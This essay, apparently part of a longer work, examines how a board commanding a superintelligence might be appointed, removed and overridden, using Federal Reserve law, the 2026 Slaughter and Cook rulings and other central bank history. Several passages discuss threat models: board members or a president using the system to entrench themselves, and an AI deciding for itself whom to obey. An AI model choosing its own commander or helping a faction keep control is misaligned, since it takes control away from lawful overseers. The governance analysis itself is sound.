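If the law cannot make an insulated board answerable enough, one alternative is to insulate it less. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, propose this for the Fed. They would make officials more accountable for how they use their powers rather than put tighter limits on the Fed's instruments, because nobody can foresee every situation, and rules written in advance would leave loopholes and block legitimate action in a crisis. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a superintelligence.

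Under Katz and Miran's plan, members of the Fed's Board would serve a single eight-year term, and the president could dismiss them at will. They could not take a job in the executive branch for four years afterwards. Katz and Miran point out that only two members have ever served a full fourteen years. The rest have a reason to time their departures to suit a sympathetic president, and long terms may therefore make members more political.

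To balance the president's new power, state governors would choose the directors of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, who would choose each bank's head. All twelve heads would vote on interest rates at every meeting, giving the Reserve Banks a majority of twelve to seven on the rate-setting committee, where the Board now has a majority of seven to five. Since each party usually holds many governorships, Katz and Miran expect the president's party to have about thirteen of the nineteen seats and the other party six.

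A similar committee in command of a superintelligence would give voters two sets of elected officials to blame. A president who controlled seven votes would need three more for a majority. But Katz and Miran would also let the president dismiss the heads of the Reserve Banks at will, and the president's appointees on the Board would have to approve their replacements. This may be tolerable when the committee sets interest rates, because a president who fired all twelve heads would alarm investors and quarrel with governors for months. But a president might be able to take control of a superintelligence by removing them for just an afternoon.

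### A citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would look for legitimacy outside elections. She is a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, whose members are drawn by lot to resemble the population and hear evidence before they decide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) argues that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, and independent of companies and governments, could help slow the development of AI.

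Landemore and Tang compare the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so each hunter needs assurance that the others will stay, and force is unnecessary. Rival countries likewise need a way to verify that the others are holding back and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators brought in by the AI companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds would not convince a rival government.

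Whether assurance is enough depends on what a lead is worth. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, and a credible witness could raise its confidence to that level. But if racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, each country does better by racing whatever it believes about the other. Landemore and Tang reject these second payoffs because a reckless race might ruin the leader too. A government that expected its lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage might disagree, and then a witness could not persuade it to slow down.

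In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed building up to a global assembly in stages. AI companies would first consult huge numbers of users through their chatbots. Smaller groups would then deliberate online, and national assemblies would feed their results into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations. The resulting principles would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments face some consequences for flouting it. Landemore admits that many signatories violate it daily.

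Ordinary people can handle a technical subject if they have time. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for research that combined DNA from different species. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), a review board that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer held months of hearings, then recommended safeguards much like those scientists had already proposed. But the board was advising a city that could control what Harvard built, while no government would have to obey a global assembly.

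A citizens' assembly that needs months to decide could not command a superintelligence in a crisis. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) describes such bodies as exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which does not normally require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. They could therefore help choose how fast a superintelligence may design its successors. A legislature could enact the chosen pace, and the model board could apply it. Every citizen would have an equal chance of a seat, and members would serve too briefly to build up power of their own.

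Once they had gone home, though, somebody else would have to notice if the board exceeded the pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on lotteries and deliberation rather than on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A newspaper, a union or an opposition party can keep asking about the pace for years.

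A global assembly would also give a voice to foreigners, whom the other arrangements leave out. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no state can govern nuclear weapons democratically on its own, because the weapons might kill foreigners, who have no say. The same is true of a superintelligence, whether a president or a board commands it.

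## Appointment, tenure and removal

Voters influence the model board mainly through the president who fills its seats. Its independence therefore depends on how soon one president can appoint a majority and how easily a president can dismiss sitting members.

### How long a majority takes

A president who serves eight years fills four of the model board's seven seats, but has a majority of appointees only in the last year if terms end on the Fed's schedule, on 31 January of even-numbered years. On that schedule, a president who takes office in January 2029 can fill seats in 2030 and 2032 and, if re-elected, in 2034 and 2036.

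The majority then outlasts the president. The other three seats open in years nine, eleven and thirteen, and the earliest of the president's own four appointees stays until year fifteen. One president's appointees would therefore control the board for eight years, seven of them after that president had left office. If the other party won the next two elections, its voters would live with the old majority until their president's last year in office.

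Real boards turn over faster because members leave early. The number of seats that open each year is seven divided by the average length of stay. If members stay for seven years instead of fourteen, one seat opens every year and a one-term president fills four. In his first term, Donald Trump appointed four new Fed governors: Randal Quarles, Richard Clarida, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller. He had inherited two empty seats, and three governors resigned in his first thirteen months. Joe Biden also appointed four in one term.

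A president can also create a vacancy by offering a member another job. Biden opened one of those four seats in 2023 by making Lael Brainard, the Board's vice chair, his chief economic adviser. A president who found a member of the superintelligence agency's board difficult could try offering that member an ambassadorship.

Someone who replaces a departing governor serves only the rest of that term. Terms therefore still end on schedule, but the replacement can then be appointed to a full term, which weakens the rule against reappointment. In an example from the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Biden appointed Lisa Cook in 2022 to finish the last two years of a term that Janet Yellen had left, and a year later he nominated her for a full term, which runs to 2038. A governor who hopes for a second appointment has a reason to please the president.

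A legislature could improve on the Fed's design by giving the board nine seats with staggered eighteen-year terms. A president who served eight years would then fill four seats, one short of a majority. The Senate could also confirm an alternate along with each member, so that a resignation would not give the sitting president an extra appointment.

### Slaughter and the argument from accountability

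Dismissal can change a board much faster than appointment. The Supreme Court decided two cases about dismissal on 29 June 2026. One, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats without accusing them of any of these, telling them that keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that he could do so because the limit on dismissal violated the separation of powers.

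Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions. In *Slaughter* he argues from accountability. The Constitution vests executive power in one president. Most of the early states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers thought this hid mistakes and let everyone escape blame. With a single president, the public knows whom to punish. But a president has to work through subordinates, and cannot answer for people he cannot dismiss. James Madison described a chain in which the lowest officers depend on those above them, the highest on the president, and the president on the community, and an official whom the president cannot remove breaks that chain.

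In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal because it considered the commission's work mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The majority in 2026 said that an agency that writes binding rules, investigates firms and takes them to court is executing the law, and it overruled what remained of the older decision. It also doubted that insulating officials from the president makes them neutral experts, since they often come to depend on Congress instead.

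Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that she accused the majority of settling one of the oldest debates in American history for all time. ABA Journal quotes her defence of "90 years of proven, workable practice" and her complaint that the new theory's exceptions are "necessary but undefined". She expected trouble at bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress had designed for nonpartisan expertise. Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner who brought the case, had proposed that courts ask only whether Congress's limits on dismissal were reasonable. The majority answered that this test would let Congress take most of the Justice Department away from the president.

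Roberts's argument applies fully to the model board. If the board gave a disastrous instruction, the president could truthfully say that the decision was not his, and voters could not dismiss the seven people who had made it. But Roberts's chain of accountability ends with voters who can replace the president. A president in command of a superintelligence might be able to avoid the next election, and subordinates who obeyed him would then be accountable to nobody else. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, raised a milder form of this worry. He wrote that Congress had given the independent agencies legislative and judicial powers as well as executive ones, and that the president now controls them all. He wants to return the legislative powers to Congress and the judicial powers to the courts.

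### Cook and the Fed's exception

In August 2025 the director of a federal housing agency accused Cook of claiming two homes at once as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Trump demanded her resignation less than half an hour after the director posted the accusation online, and five days later he announced that he had dismissed her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. She sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case proceeded. The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to suspend that order.

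The government argued that only the president could judge what counts as cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that cause meant poor performance in office or ineligibility for it. The majority rejected both positions but did not fully define cause. It set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court has to ask whether the accusation shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement.

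Roberts decided the case on the narrower ground that a governor with a fixed term and for-cause protection is entitled to notice, some explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply before the president decides whether to remove her. An exchange of documents is enough to meet this requirement, but a social media post demanding her resignation isn't.

The majority also upheld the Fed's protection itself, which the government had not challenged, on historical grounds. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then set up a bank run by directors who answered to private shareholders because, in Roberts's account, it had to restrain itself. Economists made the same commitment argument two centuries later. The First and Second Banks of the United States followed the same pattern, and the president chose only five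 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts placed the Fed in this tradition.

Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the early banks had no governmental power and did not officially set monetary policy, and that the Fed's designers had copied Germany's Reichsbank. He also found nothing in the statute about notice or a hearing. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought the Court should have issued a short ruling months earlier on the two points the lower courts had decided. In his view the lower courts were wrong on both, because misconduct before taking office can be cause for dismissal and a public office is not its holder's property.

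Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that nobody had argued the constitutional question. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it in *Cook*, and whether the exception covers everything the Fed does. Kagan had raised a related difficulty a year earlier, when she wrote that the Fed's independence has the same constitutional foundations as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025).

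Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would have protected the FTC too, while Thomas would protect neither body. Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett have not said whether the Fed's protection is constitutional. Only two justices therefore fully support the present compromise, and one change of membership could upset it. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* similarly warns that the Fed has to keep its fifth justice.

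Roberts noted that nothing stopped the president from trying again. In early August 2026, a White House aide wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until 26 August to respond (Los Angeles Times, *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor*, 2026). The letter mostly repeated the old allegations. Cook replied on the last day that any errors were unintentional and that some of the documents had called one of the homes a vacation home (Rugaber, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*, 2026). She was still in office then. Brookings thinks the case against her will be hard to win unless important new facts emerge. If Trump succeeds, his appointees will have a majority on the Board.

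### Where the model board would stand

An ordinary American statute creating the model board would probably not survive *Slaughter*, because helping the police, tracing hackers and handing out scarce medicine under a legal rule are all ways of executing the law. The board would need its own exception, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the Court might look for precedents from the founding era. Early Congresses chartered banks but did not put an independent board in command of anything like an army.

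A drafter might imitate the banks by chartering a company whose private shareholders elect most of the directors. But the Court's reasoning was about keeping politics out of monetary policy, and the judges might well decline to extend it to another subject just because the company had shareholders. The plan would also put investors in command of a superintelligence, which is hard to justify to anyone who worries about democratic control.

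Congress could try giving command of a superintelligence to the Fed itself. However, in a footnote, the majority in *Cook* declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The footnote is a warning rather than a ban, because no such law was before the Court, but almost everything a superintelligence might do is far removed from monetary policy.

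Sunstein considers it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress is allowed to create an independent AI commission, and the commission he discusses would only regulate companies. The model board faces a further objection, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the army and navy. A system that could disable an enemy's radar might be the country's most powerful weapon. If the board had sole command, the president would need the agreement of four civilians to use it.

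Congress has the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. It could probably refuse to fund a superintelligent weapon, or forbid everyone, including the president, to use it in certain ways. A law that lets officials other than the president decide when to use it would be much harder to defend.

Congress came closest to such a law in 1867. Because it distrusted President Andrew Johnson, it made him issue all military orders through General Ulysses Grant, whom he could not dismiss or send away from Washington without the Senate's consent. Johnson signed the law under protest, and Congress later repealed it. Even this law left the decisions to the president, since Grant was only supposed to pass on his orders, whereas the model board could refuse them.

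Keeping the system out of the armed forces and treating it as a civilian research machine, as a supporter of the board might, would help with vaccine research. But the same system could find flaws in an enemy's networks, and a president would surely claim it during a serious attack. The objection also applies outside America. Germany's Basic Law gives command of the armed forces to the defence minister, and to the chancellor once the country is formally in a state of defence.

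A constitutional amendment would remove both legal objections. It would need the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or 38 of the 50. Repealing it would require the same majorities, so 13 states could keep the board in command even if the other 37 voted for repeal.

### Latvia and Turkey

A treaty among the member states of the European Union protects the heads of their national central banks. No national parliament can repeal this protection alone, because changing the treaty takes the agreement of every member state. A governor serves for at least five years, and the government may dismiss him only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct. Both the governor and the Governing Council of the European Central Bank can challenge a dismissal before the European Union's Court of Justice.

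In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking bribes. It released him but barred him from his duties. Latvia argued that the ban was not a dismissal because it was temporary. In *Rimšēvičs*, decided a year later, the Court of Justice disagreed, since a government could otherwise use suspensions to put pressure on a governor. The Court annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct, but it did not rule on his guilt. Annulment was a strong remedy, since the Court usually declares that a state has broken European law and leaves the state to correct its own decision.

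Rimšēvičs went back to work and stayed until his term ended in December 2019. In 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery, in a judgment open to appeal. A rule that protects officials from invented charges will sometimes keep a guilty one in office. Europe could tolerate this because he was one of 25 members of a council that sets interest rates, but a guilty member would be more alarming on a board of seven that commanded a superintelligence.

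Latvia also had good reason to obey the judges, because it gains a great deal from belonging to the European Union. A country with a superintelligence might care much less about a foreign court's ruling. Treaty protection would therefore be more dependable for a board that several countries needed than for a national board whose country no longer needed other countries.

Turkey's governors also had fixed terms and, on paper, some protection from dismissal. After the country adopted an executive presidency in 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three of them by decree in less than two years. In July 2019 he removed Murat Çetinkaya and told members of his party that the governor had not followed instructions on interest rates. Çetinkaya's successor lasted sixteen months. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, lasted less than five and lost his job two days after raising the main rate from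 17% to 19%. His replacement cut it to 14% by the end of 2021, although inflation was rising. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022, partly because energy had become more expensive worldwide.

Each new governor of Turkey's central bank knew why Erdoğan had dismissed the last one. Roberts describes the same effect in *Cook*, where he says that a governor who knows any misstep could become a pretext for dismissal will consider that risk before voting. Erdoğan's decrees took effect almost at once. The change of governor then took months to affect prices, but a superintelligence could carry out a new commander's orders the same morning.

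### The removal dilemma

If a president can easily dismiss members of the model board, the president has command in practice. A president with three sympathetic members on the seven-member board can gain a majority by replacing one of the other four, and those who remain will know that they could be dismissed for their votes too. But if members are hard to dismiss, they may keep command of a superintelligence long after the country has lost confidence in them.

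Central banks face the same choice and usually make dismissal difficult. This is sensible because a poor governor can do only limited damage before his term ends, and the other members can outvote him. Both reasons are much weaker if four members of the model board agree on a terrible instruction.

The legal idea of cause doesn't help much in deciding when to remove a board member. It covers bribery and perhaps false statements on a mortgage application, but the member whom a country most urgently needs to remove might be honest and hard-working and still be about to approve something catastrophic. That member could be removed only if bad judgment counted as cause, and then a president could allege it whenever he disliked a vote. A court could try to separate reckless decisions from unpopular ones, but it would have to rely on evidence about their likely results, much of which would come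 from the system the board commands.

Congress can also remove officials by impeachment, which takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate has convicted only eight federal judges since 1789, so the model board's members would face little risk of removal this way. A better rule might let three-fifths of each house dismiss a board member without giving a reason. Congress could then remove a member for bad judgment, but would usually need votes from both parties, and the president could not act alone. This rule would still fail if the board used the system against legislators before they voted.

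Giving members notice before removing them creates another difficulty. The White House gave Cook about three weeks to respond. A central banker who expects to lose her job in three weeks can do little beyond casting another vote or two, but four members of the model board in that position could use the system to keep their jobs. Suspending members while someone examines the charges could prevent this, but it brings back the problem in *Rimšēvičs*. If the board is divided four to three against the president, he can tie the vote by suspending one opponent. If he suspends two, his side wins three to two without his having to prove any of the charges.

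Confirming alternates in advance would also help with this. If senators from the member's own party had chosen the alternate, the president could not use the dismissal to install an ally, though he might still hope that the alternate would be more timid.

An expiry date would avoid arguments about misconduct. The First and Second Banks had charters of twenty years. When Congress voted to renew the Second Bank's charter in 1832, Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and the bank lost its national role. A president who likes an agency can normally protect it by vetoing its repeal, but when the agency's charter is due to expire, a president who dislikes it can end it by vetoing renewal. An expiring charter for the model board would therefore stop a minority from keeping the board in command indefinitely.

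A president who vetoed renewal of the board's charter might then take command of the system. To prevent this, the law would have to name a different successor to the board, or require the system to accept no new tasks until Congress agreed on one. Congress would also have to choose the length of the charter. A short charter would give presidents frequent chances to end the board's independence, while a long one would leave a bad board in place for most of a generation.

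### Whose word the system accepts

Any rule about dismissal also has to make clear to the system who is still a member. Suppose the president announces that he has dismissed a member for cause. She says the dismissal is illegal and votes for an instruction that passes four to three. The system has to decide whether to carry out the instruction.

After President Trump announced the dismissal of Fed governor Lisa Cook on 25 August 2025, her colleagues and the Fed's staff together had to decide whether to keep treating her as a governor. On 9 September, a district court ordered the Board and its chair, Jerome Powell, not to carry out the dismissal. Fed officials had time to consult lawyers because the committee that sets interest rates normally meets eight times a year. A board commanding a superintelligence might vote on urgent instructions every day, and its members' rights would depend on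 how that one system counted the votes.

If the system relies on the president to say whether a dismissal is lawful, for-cause protection is worthless, because he can announce any cause he likes. If it relies on the board's majority, the majority can ignore lawful dismissals and might expel its opponents. Courts are better placed to decide because judges would not gain command themselves. But court orders can change quickly. In Slaughter's case, a district court ordered the government to let her work, an appeals court left that order in place, and the Supreme Court then suspended it. The Congressional Research Service describes other cases in which two officials from labour and employment boards stayed out of office during their lawsuits, while the head of the Copyright Office kept her job. A system that followed the latest order would need a ranking of the courts, a way to detect forged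 orders, and instructions for what to do if the president declared a genuine order void.

The system could also decide for itself whether the dismissal was legal. Although it might know the law better than any judge, there may be no settled answer until a court gives one. Nine justices read the same short phrase in the Federal Reserve Act and divided five to four. If the system chose an answer, it would be choosing its own commander. Assuming that the system is obedient doesn't resolve the problem, because an obedient system follows whoever has authority, and the dispute is over who that is.

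A safer rule would have the system act only on instructions that are valid whichever side is right. The board needs four votes out of seven, so an instruction would need four votes from members whose status is not in doubt. If three members' status were in doubt, all four others would have to agree. This would stop a president from gaining command by dismissing one member, and stop a lawfully dismissed member from casting the deciding vote.

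It would also let the president paralyse the board by announcing four dismissals, because only three undisputed members would remain. A stalemate would favour the president, who would still have the army and the police, while the board has little except the system. The statute could reduce the damage by listing work that continues during a dispute, such as vaccine research, and suspending anything irreversible. It could also count dismissed members until a court found some evidence against them, but then a board that deserved dismissal would keep command until the court acted.

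Whatever rules the legislature chose for appointing and removing board members, the system would need a list of current members, probably with a cryptographic key for each. Someone would have to update the list when a member died or retired. Even without a seat on the board, that person could hand command to the president by replacing enough names. The statute could require a court and both houses of Congress to confirm every change. It would also have to protect the keeper of the list as carefully as the members and specify who could dismiss the keeper.

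## Override: what happens to independence in a crisis

A government that cannot dismiss the members of an independent board may still be able to overrule them. An override is any decision by elected officials that replaces the agency's own, whether or not the law provides for it. Governments most want to override an agency during a war or financial collapse, which is also when a board commanding a superintelligence would make its most important decisions.

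### Conceding to avoid an override

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why a society might want its central bank to give way in a crisis. In her model, the government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, as Rogoff proposed, but it can overrule him if it incurs a fixed penalty, which might be a fight in parliament or public embarrassment. People form their expectations, then a shock hits the economy and the banker chooses a policy. The government either accepts that policy or incurs the penalty and sets its own.

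Suppose overruling the banker would itself leave the government 5 units worse off. If the banker's policy leaves the government 3 units worse off than its own policy would, it puts up with the disagreement. If his policy leaves it 20 units worse off, it would gain 15 by overruling him. The banker can foresee this, and because an override would give the government everything it wants, he prefers to concede just enough to prevent one. He moves his policy towards the government's until the remaining gap leaves it only 5 units worse off.

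In the inflation example based on Barro and Gordon's model, the government's loss is ½x² when inflation is x points away from the rate it wants. In normal times, once people have made their plans, the government wants inflation of 4 and the conservative banker chooses 1. The government's loss is 4.5, too small for it to override him. Then a war raises the benefit of surprise inflation from 4 to 12. The government now wants inflation of 12, while the banker would choose 3 if left alone, which would raise the government's loss to 40.5. To avoid being overridden, he raises inflation to about 8.8. That is a rise of 7.8 points, compared with 8 under the best rule society could write.

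The banker is therefore least independent when the stakes are highest, which Lohmann considers an advantage. If such emergencies come one year in twenty, people expect inflation of about 1.4 on average, compared with 4.4 if the government always set policy. The scheme assumes that the government can precisely choose the banker's preferences and the penalty for an override, which no real government can do.

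A bigger difficulty is that the banker responds to what the government stands to lose, whatever the reason. If a president values winning an election at 20, the banker would give way before the election as readily as in a war. Presidents also differ in how much they lose by overriding the banker. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models a bargain between a government, a central bank and financial markets, and predicts that a populist government willing to bear a public conflict will often win concessions without changing the law. If a president enjoyed the fight and lost only 1 by overriding, the banker would have to concede even in the disagreement worth 3.

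With these losses, the banker moves half the distance to the government's position when the disagreement is worth 20, and 95% of it when the disagreement is worth 2,000. Decisions about war often leave no room for partial concessions, since a board either disables an enemy's missiles or does not. Any penalty for overriding the model board that a government would accept in a real emergency would probably be too small to protect the board in one.

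In Lohmann's model the government never overrules the central banker, because he always concedes in time. If a country has no overrides on record, its central bank may be setting the policy it wants, or it may be conceding before the government steps in.

### Overrides in law

Several countries have written an override into their central bank laws. The weakest was the German government's right to delay a Bundesbank decision by two weeks, which no government is known to have used formally.

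Canada's override came out of a public dispute. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept credit tight while unemployment was high, and in 1961 the government asked him to resign. He refused. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his post vacant, but the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, heard his side and did not pass it. Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government had ultimate responsibility for monetary policy and should openly instruct the bank if the two could not agree.

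A 1967 law put this into effect. After consulting the governor, the finance minister may issue a written directive, which must be specific and apply for a stated period. The bank must comply, and the government must publish the directive and lay it before Parliament. People generally expect that a governor who received a directive would resign, which discourages ministers from issuing one, and none ever has.

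Britain's Treasury has a similar reserve power under the Bank of England Act 1998 to direct the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury did not use this power in the 2008 financial crisis or the 2020 pandemic. New Zealand's 1989 law let the government publish an order replacing the goal of price stability with another for up to a year, but no government used that power either.

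These clauses work partly because changes to interest rates can be briefly delayed and later reversed. If the Treasury cut rates for four weeks and Parliament then objected, the Bank could raise them again with little harm done. Similar clauses would suit some of the model board's decisions. If the board proposed to disarm a neighbouring country, a two-week delay would be valuable because it would give ministers time to argue against the plan and perhaps negotiate. But during a cyberattack, a two-week delay would amount to a refusal. And if the government could direct the system for 28 days before the legislature voted, a war might begin and end before the vote.

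### The wartime peg

American law has no such procedure for interest rates, so presidents have had to rely on agreement or pressure. In April 1942, four months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Fed agreed to hold the interest rate on short-term Treasury bills at 0.375% and cap the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5%. To do this, it had to create money to buy any bonds that nobody else would buy at those rates.

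The war ended in 1945, but the cap on long-term rates stayed. Consumer prices rose by more than 17% in the year to June 1947. President Harry Truman wanted to protect the families who had bought war bonds, and he remembered that the bonds he had bought as a soldier in the First World War had lost value afterwards.

The dispute peaked after China entered the Korean War in late 1950. The Fed wanted higher rates to contain inflation, while the Treasury wanted to borrow cheaply for another war. On 31 January 1951 Truman summoned the whole rate-setting committee to the White House, and the next day his staff wrongly announced that the Fed had promised to support the price of government bonds. Marriner Eccles, a governor whom Truman had declined to reappoint as chairman, gave reporters the committee's record of the meeting. On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced the Accord that ended the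 peg. Truman then made William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official who had negotiated it, chairman of the Fed, and Martin defended the Fed's independence too.

Lohmann's model fits 1942 well but 1951 badly, because the country was again at war in 1951 and this time the Fed won. By then shoppers could see prices rising, and the Fed had allies in Congress, including Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois. Eccles could also show that the White House had misdescribed the meeting.

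The model board would probably give way to the government at the start of a major war, and the arrangement might last for years after the war, as the cap on bond rates did. Its members would find it harder than Eccles did to give reporters the record of a meeting with the president. If the president had pressed them to use the system against an enemy's satellites, that record would be secret, and a member who leaked it might go to prison.

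### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon believed that tight money had helped him lose the 1960 presidential election. In 1970 he made his friend and adviser Arthur Burns chairman of the Fed, and joked at the ceremony that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that Nixon was right. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) uses what followed to estimate how political pressure affects prices.

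Nixon taped his conversations and Burns kept a diary, so much of the pressure is on record. In autumn 1971 Burns noted a stern letter from Nixon urging him to expand the money supply. In February 1972 Nixon heard that Burns was optimistic about the economy and so might see no need for more money. He told an adviser, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some." Later that day Nixon told Burns that he did not care what the Fed did in April, but that what it did before then could hurt him in November.

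Burns assured Nixon that he was looking after the money supply, though he never admits in his diary to changing policy for him. His colleagues' votes suggest that policy was looser than many of them wanted. Before the election of November 1972, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the rate-setting committee were for tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissenting votes were for easier policy. The historian Robert Hetzel offers a more innocent explanation, that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power rather than on monetary policy.

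Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules to count more than 800 contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton only 6. But presidents also call the Fed for advice in a recession, so the count alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore uses a statistical model that predicts each quarter's contacts, interest rates, prices and output from their past values, then attributes the differences between predicted and actual values to different causes. He defines a pressure shock as one that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also requires that such a shock explain most of the jump in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon met Burns 17 times in each of two quarters.

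Ten extra contacts between a president and Fed officials in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and eventually raise prices by about 4%. Half of Nixon's pressure for six months, or 17 contacts instead of his 34, would raise prices by 1.7 times as much, or about 7%, over a decade. An earlier draft, Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the figure above 8%. There is little sign that such pressure increases output or employment.

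These estimates are quite uncertain. The method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so the finding is only that they keep rising for years afterward. The 7% estimate also counts all 17 contacts as pressure. Even the range with a 68% chance of containing the effect on prices is entirely above zero only at some points in the decade. In *Discussion*, a comment on an earlier draft, Handlan (2024) pointed to the many other shocks of the 1970s. One came in 1971 itself, when Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold. Drechsel answers that a model without the data on contacts finds only a short-lived rise in prices from that year's events. He adds that including Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gives results similar to those from Nixon alone. Prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so pressure on this scale would explain only a small part of the rise.

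Nixon pressured Burns in frequent private meetings, without dismissing him or changing any law. His motive was to win an election rather than to meet a wartime emergency. A president could treat the chair of the model board in the same way, and if the chair privately gave in, the support of three other members would be enough to issue the instruction. Drechsel finds that pressure on a central bank raises people's expectations of inflation much more than an ordinary rate cut does, and argues that this is because people notice the pressure. Investors who suspect a central bank of giving way demand higher interest rates, which partly defeats the purpose. No market would react this way to suspected pressure on the model board, so secrecy might help the president more than it helped Nixon.

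### The Bundesbank's defeat and its victory

In early February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall opened, Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered East Germany a currency union. Karl Otto Pöhl, the president of the Bundesbank, had just publicly called the idea premature, and Kohl had not told him the offer was coming.

That spring the Bundesbank recommended converting most East German wages and savings at two East German marks for one Deutschmark. East Germans protested, and many were already moving west. The government instead converted wages and pensions at one for one, along with savings of up to 4,000 marks for most adults. It converted most of the remaining savings at two for one. The union took effect on 1 July. Pöhl later called the result a disaster, and he left office in 1991, about four years early.

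Kohl did not need the two-week delay, because the law let the Bundesbank only advise on the currency conversion. A government facing the model board could try something similar by declaring that a use of the system was a matter of diplomacy or defence and so outside the mandate. The more important the decision, the more tempting this would be. The conversion also happened only once, so the Bundesbank had no chance to win the argument later.

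It still controlled interest rates. As inflation rose above 4%, it raised its discount rate, one of its main lending rates, to 8.75% in July 1992, the highest since the Second World War. The government and the bank were then working against each other, which was expensive for Germany and for the neighbours whose currencies were tied to the mark. A board controlling a superintelligence might likewise lose an argument over whether to fight a war and then refuse to let the system help win it.

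In 1997 the Bundesbank mostly won a smaller dispute. Germany was trying to keep its budget deficit within 3% of national income, the limit for joining the euro. The Bundesbank valued its gold at about a quarter of the market price, and in May the finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed revaluing it and having the bank pay part of the gain to the government that year. The Bundesbank publicly called this an interference with its independence. Germans largely sided with the bank, and the proposal embarrassed a government that had warned other countries against creative accounting. Within a week Waigel agreed to postpone the payment until 1998, too late to reduce the 1997 deficit.

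Lohmann's model explains the difference. In 1990 the government thought the country's future was at stake, and an override carried little political risk because the law supported it and voters in the East wanted the generous rate. In 1997 an override would have helped the government somewhat to meet a budget target, but public opposition made it politically damaging. A board commanding a superintelligence would more often face a situation like the one in 1990. Voters would probably defend a respected agency against an accounting trick, but many would want the president to take charge during an attack on their country.

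### Joint action in 2008 and 2020

In a financial crisis it can be hard to tell whether anyone has overruled the central bank, because the bank and the finance ministry act together. In March 2008 the Fed, with the Treasury's support, lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. That September it agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke then went to Congress together to ask for what became a $700 billion rescue fund. In March 2009 the Fed and the Treasury reaffirmed in a joint statement that the Fed was independent in monetary policy, and said that decisions to influence who gets credit belong to the government.

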